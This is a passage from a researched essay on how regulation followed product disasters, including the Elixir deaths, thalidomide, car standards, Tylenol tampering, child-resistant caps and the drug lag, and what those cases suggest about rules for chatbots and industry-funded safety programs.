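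In September 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug against bacterial infections that patients had used safely as tablets and powder. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), an account in the FDA's magazine, notes that medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys. The mixture killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* (Akst, 2013).

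The FDA put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search and recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. One inspector found a bottle on a fresh grave, where the dead man's family had left his medicines. The agency could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it had none. If Massengill had called it a solution, the FDA would have had no legal power to recover it.

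Congress passed the new law the following June. The usual account, which Ballentine roughly follows, is that the deaths led Congress to pass a bill that industry had blocked. FDLI says it is hard to know whether the law would have passed without public support. Cavers, however, writes that there was seldom any reason to doubt that some new law would pass, and that the real struggle was to keep it from being weak. He admits he was biased, but he had also watched the negotiations.

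Cavers also reports that the stalled bill contained no premarket review. Its drafters were told to work within the FDA's existing role, which was mostly to detect violations after they occurred. Cavers thought a workable licensing system would have protected consumers much better, but the bill's later troubles convinced him that Congress would not have accepted one. Copeland proposed safety review for new drugs only after the Elixir deaths, in a separate bill that the Senate passed without debate, and the House added a similar provision to the main bill. Cavers thought it "quite possible" that the disaster would have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier versions, because none of them required a test before sale. The deaths therefore influenced the law's content at least as much as its timing.

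They did not end the opposition, however. In the last fight of 1938, apple growers, who sprayed their fruit with lead arsenate, wanted courts to have wide powers to overturn federal limits on the residue. The secretary of agriculture warned that he would rather keep the 1906 law than accept their clause. The House passed the clause anyway, about eight months after the poisonings, and negotiators from the two chambers had to soften it before the bill could become law.

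### Thalidomide

The most famous test of premarket review began in 1960, when an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Under the 1938 Act, a company could begin selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly asked for better safety data and became concerned about British reports of nerve damage. While she and the company argued, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected roughly 10,000 babies worldwide. The company withdrew its application in March 1962.

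A Cato Institute article (2024) disputes the legend that the FDA foresaw the danger, noting that the agency learned of the birth defects when the public did. This correction is fair, but it does not show that the review was useless. Kelsey needed only the power to keep the drug off the market until the company answered her questions, and by then the evidence had arrived from countries that had allowed it. Wildavsky could reasonably reply that Americans benefited from other people's trial and error. If every country had waited, no one would have learned about the birth defects from widespread use, and tests on pregnant animals were not yet routine.

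The protection was also incomplete, because the company had given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called clinical trials. The law allowed such trials without FDA approval, and some of the doctors' patients had babies with the defects.

Here too, Congress already had a bill. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on the drug industry since 1959, largely about prices, and thalidomide gave his bill the support it had lacked. The main change in the resulting 1962 law was that companies had to prove their drugs were effective, which would not have stopped thalidomide because it was an effective sedative. Other provisions addressed the disaster more directly by ending the rule that approved drugs automatically after 60 days and by tightening control of drug trials.

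Britain, where the drug had been on general sale, responded by creating a Committee on the Safety of Drugs and a "yellow card" system for reporting side effects, according to *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)*, a history of another drug. Companies submitted drugs to the committee voluntarily, and Parliament did not pass a law making licensing compulsory until 1968. The United States had far fewer victims but changed its law within a year, probably because it already had a regulator and a pending bill.

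### Cars, medicine bottles and window blinds

American car safety law was a response to many separate crashes rather than a single disaster. More than 47,000 people died on the country's roads in 1965, mostly in crashes that killed one or two people. During the 1950s, researchers at Cornell University collected crash records and showed how people died when doors burst open or steering columns struck their chests. A House subcommittee began hearings on traffic safety in 1956. In 1964 Congress required safety features on cars the federal government bought, which gave regulators a draft set of standards.

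Car safety drew much more publicity in 1965 and 1966. Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a book that blamed car design for many injuries. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him. After this was revealed, the company's president had to apologize before a Senate subcommittee on national television. The scandal gave reporters and senators someone to blame, although it revealed nothing new about steering columns. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966, and the first broad set of standards applied to new cars from January 1968.

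The fastest rule concerned medicine packaging. In late September and early October 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that somebody had filled with cyanide. Manufacturers already knew how to seal a package, but few people had thought that the poisoning of medicine on shop shelves needed a rule. On 5 November, 37 days after the first deaths, the FDA published a rule requiring most medicines sold without a prescription to have packaging that would show signs of tampering.

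The FDA could act quickly for reasons that rarely apply together. It could use powers it already had, seals were cheap, and the manufacturer was itself a victim of the crime. Drug companies wanted a national rule because frightened customers had stopped buying and local governments were starting to write their own rules. But the first version of the rule did not protect capsules well enough. A woman in New York State died from poisoned Tylenol in 1986, and the FDA later tightened the requirements.

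Deaths from window-blind cords, unlike those from the Elixir, did not quickly lead to a mandatory rule. A toddler can strangle silently in a looped cord within minutes. The CPSC and manufacturers issued a joint warning in 1985. Researchers writing in the medical journal JAMA in 1997 counted 183 such deaths between 1981 and 1995, more than the Elixir caused. Cordless designs existed, but the industry adopted a voluntary standard in 1996 and revised it repeatedly. Since an adequate voluntary standard normally rules out a mandatory one, each revision gave the CPSC a reason to wait.

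Parents and consumer groups petitioned for a binding rule in 2013. The CPSC approved two in November 2022, one for blinds that shops keep in stock and one for blinds made to order. The D.C. Circuit struck down the made-to-order rule in 2023 because the CPSC had withheld data from public comment and mishandled its cost-benefit analysis.

### How long the rules took

| Product and rule | First documented warning | Binding rule | Delay from warning | Delay from the triggering event |
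|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats: basic inspection | 1817, Philadelphia inquiry | 1838 | 21 years | 73 days (*Moselle*) |
| Steamboats: detailed standards | 1817 | 1852 | 35 years | 33 days (*Henry Clay*) |
| Steamboats: national inspection service | 1817 | 1871 | 54 years | Almost 6 years (*Sultana*) |
| US drugs: safety review before sale | 1933, draft of a stronger law | 1938 | 5 years | About 8 months (Elixir) |
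| US drugs: proof of effectiveness | 1959, Senate hearings | 1962 | 3 years | About 11 months (thalidomide) |
| British drugs: compulsory licensing | 1961, reports of birth defects | 1968 | 7 years | 7 years (thalidomide) |
| Cars: federal safety standards | 1956, House hearings | 1966 | 10 years | About 9 months (Nader's book) |
| Medicines: tamper-evident packaging | 1982, the deaths themselves | 1982 | 37 days | 37 days (Tylenol) |
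| Window blinds: accessible cords | 1985, joint safety warning | 2022 | 37 years | No single event |

The starting dates are debatable. Surgeons were complaining about car dashboards in the 1930s, and counting from then would triple the delay for cars. The binding-rule dates are when a government adopted the law or regulation. For cars, that was over a year before standards applied to most new models.

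Still, the choice of dates does not fully explain the difference between the two delays. Warnings usually went without a binding rule for years or decades, while most of the triggering events led to one within a year. The number of deaths does not predict how quickly a rule followed. Road crashes killed far more people than any other hazard in the table, and blind cords killed more than Tylenol and the Elixir together. Rules came quickly after sudden deaths from one named product and after a scandal involving a named company, but not after deaths that happened one at a time in private homes. Chatbot harms also mostly happen in private and one at a time, although a lawsuit with a full transcript can make a single death very public.

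### Whether the disasters caused the rules

Political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin observed in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) that finding a crisis before a law does not show how one led to the other. That caution applies to the table, which makes disasters look like powerful causes. The paper describes a "tragedy narrative" in which a dramatic event rouses the public, whose outcry pushes politicians to regulate. This narrative competes with capture theory, which holds that industries obtain the regulations that suit them. The events in these stories of tragedy vary widely, from Nader's book to the slow discovery of thalidomide's harms. Carpenter and Sin thought that scholars had accepted the narrative too easily, and that hardly anyone had examined it because it was so familiar.

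They examined the 1938 Act, one of the most favourable cases for the tragedy narrative, using Senator Copeland's papers and the records of the FDA, Congress and the American Medical Association. For the narrative to hold, the public must learn of the event, demand action, and thereby change what legislators do.

Cavers's account gives reason to doubt that public outcry drove the Act. Newspapers and radio stations publicized the Elixir, but mainly to warn people not to take it. Cavers thought that only a small fraction of the public ever knew that Congress had passed a new law. Five months after it passed, consumer organizations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill.

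Officials and organized groups may have mattered more. Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, used the Elixir deaths to argue that the government should control the distribution of powerful drugs. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's later history of the agency, describes how FDA officials used such opportunities to seek wider powers. On this account, a disaster helps people who already want a rule, because it gives them an argument opponents find hard to answer in public. The steamboat and thalidomide cases also fit this account, since a bill or an expert report was ready before the event. The account also explains why a rule sometimes fits the disaster badly, as in 1962: its supporters had designed much of it for another purpose.

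People usually write the history of a law by starting from the law and looking back for the event that came before it, so they rarely come across disasters that produced no law. This is a selection problem, because cases enter the record only if a law was passed. To learn whether disasters cause rules, one would have to compare how often rules follow disasters with how often they appear without one. That requires counting disasters that led to no law as well as laws passed without a prior disaster.

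In a dangerous industry, moreover, a new law will nearly always follow a recent disaster. Seven boiler explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the 1852 Act, about one explosion every five weeks, according to *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry. Even if Congress had chosen the date at random, the law would probably have followed an explosion by a few weeks, about as long as it followed the *Henry Clay*.

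Some drug disasters of the 1930s did not lead to new safety rules. In 1930 a poisonous additive in Jamaica ginger, a medicine that many drank for its alcohol during Prohibition, paralysed thousands of Americans. An association of victims, which claimed 30,000 members, unsuccessfully asked the federal government for compensation. *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia*, a history of American health policy, reports that policy did not change. Neighbours blamed the victims, and many victims blamed themselves. Campbell could also point to dinitrophenol, a drug that had blinded and killed people and was still doing so in 1937. The law had the same gap during all of these poisonings, but the Elixir killed quickly, came from one company, and had many child victims, whom nobody could blame.

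Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Recalibrating risk*, suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy also produced no significant regulatory change. For their own case studies, they say they chose crises that did lead to new rules, because they wanted to learn how the rules came about. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) examined seven major American financial laws from 1913 to 2020 and found no consistent pattern of response to crises. Its explanation gives more weight to chance, temporary coalitions and people with proposals of their own.

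*Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* (Kahn, 2007) provides the most direct test of whether disasters change legislators' minds. It examines votes in Congress after five events: the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the toxic waste at Love Canal, the Bhopal gas leak and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. On average, representatives became less likely to support bills connected with these events. In a news report on the study, *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), Kahn explains that a disaster lets campaigners propose more ambitious bills, which lose moderate votes.

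His study counts against the idea that a shock unites legislators behind a rule. It does not show that disasters prevent regulation, since a bill may reach a vote only because of a disaster and then pass by a smaller margin. Unanimity seems more likely when the remedy is cheap, as it was for medicine bottles.

### Rules without a triggering disaster

Balleisen and colleagues give one clear example of a rule that no crisis preceded, the Acid Rain Program of 1990, which capped sulphur emissions from American power plants. Pollution had already been damaging lakes and forests for years. A rule passed without a disaster is therefore not always anticipatory, because lawmakers may have acted on slow, well-documented harm.

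The same is true of early aviation. American pilots and passengers died in crashes throughout the 1920s, but no single crash produced the Air Commerce Act of 1926. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent checks on AI companies, says industry leaders championed the Act because they believed aircraft would not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. The government tightened its standards considerably after later accidents, including a collision of two airliners over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Starting early did not prevent those disasters, but by 1956 the government was adding to a system of licences and inspections it had run for thirty years.

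The Food Additives Amendment of 1958 is a closer parallel to premarket review, because it required companies to show that a new additive was safe before they used it in food. The law grew out of congressional hearings that began in 1950 on the growing number of chemicals in the food supply. No mass poisoning on the scale of the Elixir occurred between the hearings and the law. By then, however, premarket review of new drugs was twenty years old, and Congress could extend that familiar method to food additives.

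Rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another, are a clearer case of acting before harm occurs. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments because of dangers that nobody had observed. Two years later, the US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines that bound the researchers it funded. It loosened them as experience showed that the early fears were exaggerated. This is a precedent for acting on foreseen harm, but it involved a small profession that depended largely on one funder, and the technique was not yet used in products for sale.

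In several of these cases, people inside the field wanted the rule. Biologists feared an accident and a public reaction against their work, and aircraft makers needed to win over people who were afraid to fly. OpenAI's support for common youth-safety standards resembles the aviation case, since a leading company is asking for rules that would also bind its rivals. But aviation's leaders thought their market could not grow without safety rules, whereas OpenAI built ChatGPT's huge audience without common standards.

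## What waiting cost and what acting early cost

Steam boilers, untested medicines and blind cords all hurt people for years between the first warning and a binding rule. What each delay cost depends on how well the rule worked once it existed. If a rule prevents a known share of deaths, the cost of waiting for it is roughly:

*deaths per year × share of deaths the rule prevents × years of delay*

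Acting too early also does harm, which is the number of people who lose a useful product, times the good it would have done each of them per year, times the years until somebody corrects the rule. Researchers can use death certificates to count deaths caused by waiting, but there is no comparable record of patients who never received a medicine that would have helped them. Estimates of the harm from acting too early are therefore more indirect and more contested.

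### Safety caps and child poisoning

The Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 led to American rules requiring child-resistant packaging for about 30 kinds of medicine and household chemical, including aspirin from 1972. *Chasing red herrings*, a paper on how children open medicine vials, quotes the Act's definition, which requires only that a package be "significantly difficult" for children under five to open within a reasonable time. Some children will still open the package, but the delay gives an adult time to notice.

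*Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities From 1972 Through 2018* (Qin, 2020) reports 216 poisoning deaths among American children under five in 1972, 73 in 1980, 49 in 1990 and 17 in 2018. Caps don't explain the whole decline, because deaths were already falling before the rule. *Targeted Intervention in the Control of Accidental Drug Overdoses by Children* (Palmisano, 1981) reports about 2.3 poisoning deaths per 100,000 preschool children each year between 1953 and 1963, but only about 1.4 in 1972. Qin's count also includes deaths that no cap could have prevented. Ten of the 17 deaths in 2018 were in a category for narcotics and hallucinogens, which may include illegal drugs.

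Palmisano, a pediatrician, gives part of the credit to smaller bottles. At about the time of the cap rule, the FDA and manufacturers agreed to sell flavoured children's aspirin in packages of no more than 36 tablets. Time's *Drugs*, a news item on the limit, explains that each tablet contained 1¼ grains of aspirin, so a full bottle held 45 grains. An FDA doctor put the danger threshold at one grain per pound of body weight. A 45-pound five-year-old who emptied the bottle would be sick but almost certainly recover, while a 22-pound toddler would swallow about twice the threshold. The American limit was a compromise, as the FDA had asked for 25 tablets, the limit Canada adopted.

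To isolate the effect of child-resistant caps, CPSC staff compared actual death rates with the rates they would have expected without the rule. They allowed for the general fall in accidental child deaths, changes in how much medicine people used, and a decline in deaths from excessive doses of aspirin given as treatment. CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* estimates that caps cut the death rate from oral prescription medicines by up to 45%. With aspirin included, it estimates that caps had saved about 700 children since the early 1970s. The staff later raised their estimate to more than 900.

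### A worked example: aspirin

The harm from delay is easiest to estimate for aspirin, because bottles with safety caps were on sale long before the law required them. St. Joseph's aspirin, first advertised with a safety cap in 1958, was the first medicine sold with one, according to Duke University Libraries. *Child-resistant closure* (Tenenbein, 2017) recounts that the better-known Palm N' Turn cap came from a Canadian contest with a $1,500 prize. The doctor behind the contest had watched ten years of poison education fail. The winner, a toolmaker for the car industry, patented his design in 1967. The American rule followed in 1972, so the delay was 14 years counting from the St. Joseph's cap, or five counting from the patent.

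Before the rule, almost 150 American children a year died of aspirin poisoning, according to Time. *Effect of Safety Packaging on Aspirin Ingestion by Children* compared reports from poison control centres and national health statistics before the rule with those from two to three years after it. It estimated that safety caps reduced the number of children swallowing baby aspirin by 45% to 55%, and other aspirin by 40% to 45%. If caps also reduced deaths by 45%, they would have saved about 67 children in each year that the rule was delayed.

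This assumes that deaths fall in proportion to ingestions and that nothing else would have reduced them. The CPSC, which made neither assumption, estimated that caps lowered the aspirin death rate by at most 0.88 per million children under five. The United States had about 17 million such children in the early 1970s, so that is at most about 15 deaths a year.

| Delay counted from | Years until the 1972 rule | Deaths, at 67.5 a year | Deaths, at 15 a year |
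|---|---|---|---|
| First capped aspirin advertised, 1958 | 14 | 945 | 210 |
| Palm N' Turn patent, 1967 | 5 | 338 | 75 |

The lower rate is probably more accurate for the years just before the rule, when other changes had already made aspirin less deadly. It may understate the deaths from waiting in the early 1960s, when there were more to prevent. Neither rate accounts for the families who were already buying capped bottles. Waiting probably led to the deaths of dozens of children, and perhaps several hundred, but the estimate depends heavily on which published effect one uses.

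### Whether caps made parents careless

The economist W. Kip Viscusi disputed that the caps had reduced poisonings. *The Lulling Effect* (1984) found no significant effect on aspirin poisonings, and found that more children swallowed other painkillers after 1972. He suggested that parents left the caps off because they were hard to open, or trusted a "child proof" bottle and stopped putting it out of reach. Careless storage would then expose children to other medicines without safety caps. Viscusi extended the analysis in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* and found no downward shift in poisonings from any group of products that had the caps.

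Viscusi looked for a fall beyond the existing trend. This is a stricter test than the earlier ingestion study's simple before-and-after comparison, which attributes to the caps any decline that was already under way. But acetaminophen, the drug in Tylenol, became much more popular in the 1970s, so more children lived in homes that contained it. This could also explain Viscusi's evidence on other painkillers. He accepted that he could not separate the rule's effect from other changes in behaviour during the decade.

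Later evidence confirms that people misuse the caps. An investigation of child poisonings published by the CDC, the American public-health agency, found that somebody had failed to resecure the cap in 18% of incidents, and that 25% involved medicine kept in a different container. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, a 2026 review, notes that more than half of child poisonings involve substances in packaging that meets the rules, but still describes the packaging as one of the most effective measures against child poisoning.

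None of this shows that parents were more careful before the caps. If they had relaxed enough to cancel the benefit, total poisoning deaths should have stayed about the same, because deaths from other products would have offset the aspirin deaths that the caps prevented. In Qin's figures, which cover medicines and household chemicals, deaths fell from 216 in 1972 to 105 in 1976. Lulling may have reduced the benefit of caps, but it is unlikely to have eliminated it.

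The same worry applies to chatbots. A parent who hears that an app has a "teen mode" may stop asking what their child talks to it about.

### Car standards and risky driving

The estimated benefits of car safety standards are far larger. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, has been evaluating its standards since 1975. *Lives saved by vehicle safety technologies* (Kahane, 2015) combines those evaluations to estimate how many lives were saved from 1960 to 2012. It starts with the people who died in crashes and uses the measured effectiveness of each device to estimate how many more would have died without it. For example, if seat belts prevent 45% of the deaths that would otherwise occur in a certain kind of crash, and 55 belted drivers die in such crashes, the estimate is that 100 would have died without belts, so belts saved 45 lives.

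Kahane's total was 613,501 lives saved, more than 330,000 of them by seat belts, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*. Collision Repair Mag reports that a more recent NHTSA study, covering 1968 to 2019, estimates that more than 860,000 deaths and 49 million nonfatal injuries were prevented, with benefits of $17.3 trillion and costs of about $1 trillion.

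These figures reflect more than the effect of federal rules. Carmakers had introduced some of the devices before any standard required them, and belt use depended partly on later state laws. NHTSA was also judging its own work. More fundamentally, Kahane's method takes the number of crashes as given. If safer cars encourage people to drive faster and crash more, it counts the lives belts save in the extra crashes but not the deaths those crashes cause.

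Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, had made this argument in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He used road deaths from 1947 to 1965 to predict how many people would have died without the federal standards, then compared the prediction with actual deaths up to 1972. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been about 20% higher without the new equipment, but Peltzman found no overall reduction. Fewer car occupants died than he had predicted, but more pedestrians did, and he concluded that drivers took more risks because they were better protected.

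Leon Robertson, an injury researcher, objected that Peltzman's totals included vehicles, such as motorcycles, that the car standards did not cover. In *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981), Robertson compared cars built before and after the standards while both were on the road. He estimated that the standards prevented about 37,000 deaths between 1975 and 1978. He did not have to predict what roads would have been like without regulation, but older cars and their drivers may differ from newer cars and their drivers in other ways.

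Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) tested the behavioural claim more directly in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*. American states passed belt laws at different times, so they could see how deaths changed as belt use rose. Belts reduced deaths overall, and the study found no significant evidence that wearing one made people drive more dangerously. But the benefit was considerably smaller than NHTSA had assumed. Peltzman was right that an engineering estimate cannot settle the matter, but later evidence has largely contradicted his claim that drivers cancelled out the whole benefit. NHTSA's totals may well be too high, but they would have to be far too high for the standards to have cost more than they were worth.

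### The drug lag

Peltzman also produced a well-known estimate of the harm from too much caution. He studied the 1962 law, passed after thalidomide, that made American drug companies prove their drugs were effective. Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, illustrates the burden with one company that submitted 27 pages to the FDA for a new product in 1938 and about 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic in 1968.

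Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated claims had been fooling doctors before 1962, demand for each new drug would have started high and fallen as doctors learned the truth. He found that demand four years after a drug's launch was much the same as at the start. He concluded that the law had little waste to prevent, and he valued that benefit at about $100 million a year. He also found that companies introduced fewer new drugs after 1962 and that demand for each was lower. He estimated that lost drugs and information cost patients $300 million to $400 million a year and that weaker competition cost them another $50 million. Subtracting the benefit left patients with a net loss of $250 million to $350 million a year.

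The weak point is the assumption that what doctors buy shows what a drug is worth. At a Senate hearing in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson mentioned a drug that doctors often prescribed, though most experts thought they should hardly ever use it. If doctors did not learn from experience, steady demand would not show that a drug worked. Nelson also demanded that Peltzman name one significant drug that Americans were missing. Peltzman replied that he was not a pharmacologist and that many of the losses were drugs nobody had developed.

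William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared drugs introduced in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971 and found that the United States lagged well behind. His examples included two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, that could help some patients with asthma or heart failure who could not tolerate the one similar drug on the American market. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. Staff told Seidman that one official, who distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs, had been able to block approvals.

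In 1973 the FDA told Nelson's committee that Americans were not missing any valuable drug "known to be safe and effective". Seidman points out that this was nearly circular, because the FDA counted a drug as known to be safe and effective only when the evidence met its own approval standard. The following year Richard Crout, who ran the FDA's Bureau of Drugs, withdrew the statement. He called any lag in important drugs an "inevitable result" of the legal standards, but he opposed repealing them.

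Practolol, one of Wardell's examples, later became an argument for the other side. It damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use in Britain in the mid-1970s. The delay in the United States kept a useful drug from some Americans but also protected others from serious injury. An economist working for a government review of the FDA thought the evidence was too weak to judge firmly whether the 1962 law had helped or hurt consumers overall.

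The dispute did show why officials tend to err on the side of delay. FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt said he could not find a single congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticizing approvals were too frequent to count.

But premarket review doesn't have to cause long delays. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2012) reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that the FDA reviewed new medicines faster than its European and Canadian counterparts between 2001 and 2010. By then drug companies were paying fees that funded more reviewers. A government that set up a review system for chatbots would also have to decide how much to spend on speed.

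### Red flags and false alarms

Opponents of early rules often cite Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865. It required someone carrying a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle, and it limited speeds to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Parliament repealed the flag requirement in 1896 and raised the speed limit to 14 miles an hour. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* repeats the common claim that these rules cost Britain its lead in cars, but adds in a footnote that proving it is beyond the note's scope.

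The Act is also a poor example of a rule based on imagined harm, because Members of Parliament described fatal accidents that had already happened and machines nine feet wide on lanes twelve feet wide. It could not have held back petrol cars for three decades, since Karl Benz and Gottlieb Daimler only introduced theirs in the 1880s. It plausibly slowed development for about ten years, but other causes contributed and nobody has separated their effects from the Act's.

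Parliament defined the vehicles it regulated too broadly. It was worried about steam engines weighing up to 14 tons, but it regulated every vehicle that an animal did not pull, so a one-ton car later fell under the same rule. A chatbot law that covers anything able to hold a conversation could be too broad in the same way. An expiry date would limit the damage, because legislators would have to decide whether to renew an outdated rule.

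The European Environment Agency looked for false alarms more systematically. In a chapter of its *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of precaution had called needless regulation. They judged only four to be real false alarms: food irradiation, saccharin, a fungal disease of American maize, and the American response to swine flu in 1976. The swine flu response did real harm. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and some of them developed a rare paralysing illness.

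In the remaining 84 cases, Hansen and Tickner judged that the risk was real or still uncertain, that no regulation had followed the alarm, or that critics had misdescribed the dispute. The number of false alarms they found depends on these judgments. Louis Anthony Cox (2007), a risk analyst, criticized an earlier version of the study in *Regulatory False Positives: True, False, or Uncertain?* He argued that it had labelled some risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as measurements. A study that did this would find few false alarms even if there were many.

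The 88 cases were disputed ones that critics had chosen, not a sample of early rules, so four out of 88 is not an error rate for precaution either. When a rule keeps a safe product off the market, evidence of the mistake also tends to be missing because nobody uses the product. The study gives good reason to doubt lists of supposed regulatory scares, but it leaves open how often early rules are wrong.

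### What early chatbot rules might cost

Civil-liberties groups object most strongly to age limits. To keep minors out, a company has to check everyone's age, which may mean asking adults for identity documents or a face scan. Those records can leak. In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, disclosed that hackers might have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users, collected in connection with age checks. People may also avoid asking a chatbot about abortion, sexuality or an abusive partner if they have to identify themselves first.

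Estimating age from behaviour avoids most of the paperwork but makes mistakes. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and a system correctly flags 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of adults. It will miss 10 minors and flag 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of the people it flags are adults. Being flagged is a nuisance if it only switches on a more cautious version of the chatbot, but a much heavier burden if it locks the user out until they send in a passport.

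Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns on internet policy, argues in *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* that broad age limits also restrict speech, because young people use chatbots to learn and to express themselves. The group accepts age limits for erotic chatbots but opposes the GUARD Act, a Senate bill, because it thinks the bill defines companions so broadly that minors would lose access to almost any chatbot. It also argues that a company that only has to exclude children has less reason to make its product safe for everyone else. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Mullin (2026) objects in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that another federal bill would impose a single arrangement between parents and teenagers on all families.

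These objections are strong against bans and identity checks but much weaker against a rule about how the chatbot behaves with everyone, such as requiring it to refer suicidal users to crisis services, because nobody has to prove their age. Public Knowledge itself would rather companies give minors a separate, more restrictive model than shut them out, although those companies would still have to work out which users are minors.

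Public Knowledge also worries about small developers. It says OpenAI, which it valued at $500 billion, can treat an occasional wrongful-death suit as a nuisance. A few engineers who publish an open-source model, which anyone may download and adapt, could face the same liability for a use they never foresaw and have no money to defend themselves. If they stop publishing, users will have fewer choices. Placing the main duty on whoever offers the chatbot to the public would protect these engineers while still covering small companies that offer companion apps, which Public Knowledge wants to hold accountable.

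### Whether chatbots help lonely or distressed people

The more chatbots help users, the more users would lose from a restrictive rule. The most encouraging trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built for mental-health treatment. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and gave about half of them access for four weeks while the rest waited. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, more than in the waiting group. But staff monitored the conversations and could step in, and a treatment is more likely to look effective when compared with waiting than with another treatment. The trial supports access to a supervised clinical tool, but provides little evidence about a companion app that a teenager finds in an app store.

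Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The effect appeared repeatedly over a week, and users who felt heard by the chatbot benefited more. A week is too short to show whether people begin to rely on the chatbot in place of friends.

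Longer experiments have had less favourable results. In a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation. At the end, people who had chosen to use it more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT helped or harmed its average user.

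Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the design choice regulators are debating. In trials with 3,532 people, they varied how strongly a model's replies encouraged a relationship with the user. Participants enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions at first, but over four weeks their enjoyment faded while their attachment grew. A month of heavy use produced no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. If that result holds up, limiting relationship-seeking behaviour would take away some of users' pleasure but little of their well-being.

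Some benefits are too rare for these trials to detect. Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 of them volunteered that the app had stopped them from thinking about or attempting suicide. Nobody can check what would have happened to those 30 without it, and a survey of current users leaves out anyone whom the app drove away or harmed too badly to answer. Still, even a few real cases would matter when deciding whether to withdraw the product.

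Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21, and 93% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice said the advice was helpful. This is weak evidence that the advice was good, since people also tend to like chatbots that flatter them. The trials above measured changes in symptoms or loneliness more carefully, but they enrolled adults, while the strictest proposed rules would apply to minors.

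## Whether safety programs paid for by industry reduced harm

When people blame a product for injuries, its makers often pay for programs meant to prevent them. Cigarette companies paid for advertisements telling teenagers not to smoke, bookmakers put up posters about when to stop betting, and social media companies built supervision tools for parents. The case for letting chatbot companies lead on safety depends partly on whether programs like these reduced harm.

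Companies rarely measure whether the safety programs they pay for reduce harm. They usually report how many people saw a campaign or remember its slogan, and sometimes how many say they intend to follow its advice. A convincing evaluation needs a comparison group, ideally a randomly assigned one, and few industry programs have had one.

### Tobacco

American cigarette companies began paying for youth smoking prevention in the 1980s. Landman, Ling and Glantz (2002), in *Tobacco industry youth smoking prevention programs*, examined nearly 500 internal documents released through lawsuits. They concluded that the companies started the programs to prevent legislation. The programs presented smoking as an adult choice and did not discuss its dangers. In one document, the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, said it hoped this theme "might prevent or delay further regulation of the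 tobacco industry".

Tobacco companies evaluated their youth anti-smoking programs by their political effects. UCSF's *Tobacco industry youth anti-smoking programs designed to promote the industry, study shows* (2002) describes a 1991 Philip Morris document that defined success as fewer bills restricting sales and marketing, and more laws favourable to the industry. The Tobacco Institute asked its lobbyists to rate the programs as a legislative tool. The researchers found no company study of whether the programs reduced teenage smoking. *Harmful Marketing*, a 2025 paper on advertising and health, describes a similar use of a campaign aimed at parents. The industry introduced it in states considering limits on marketing to young people, and used it to reassure legislators.

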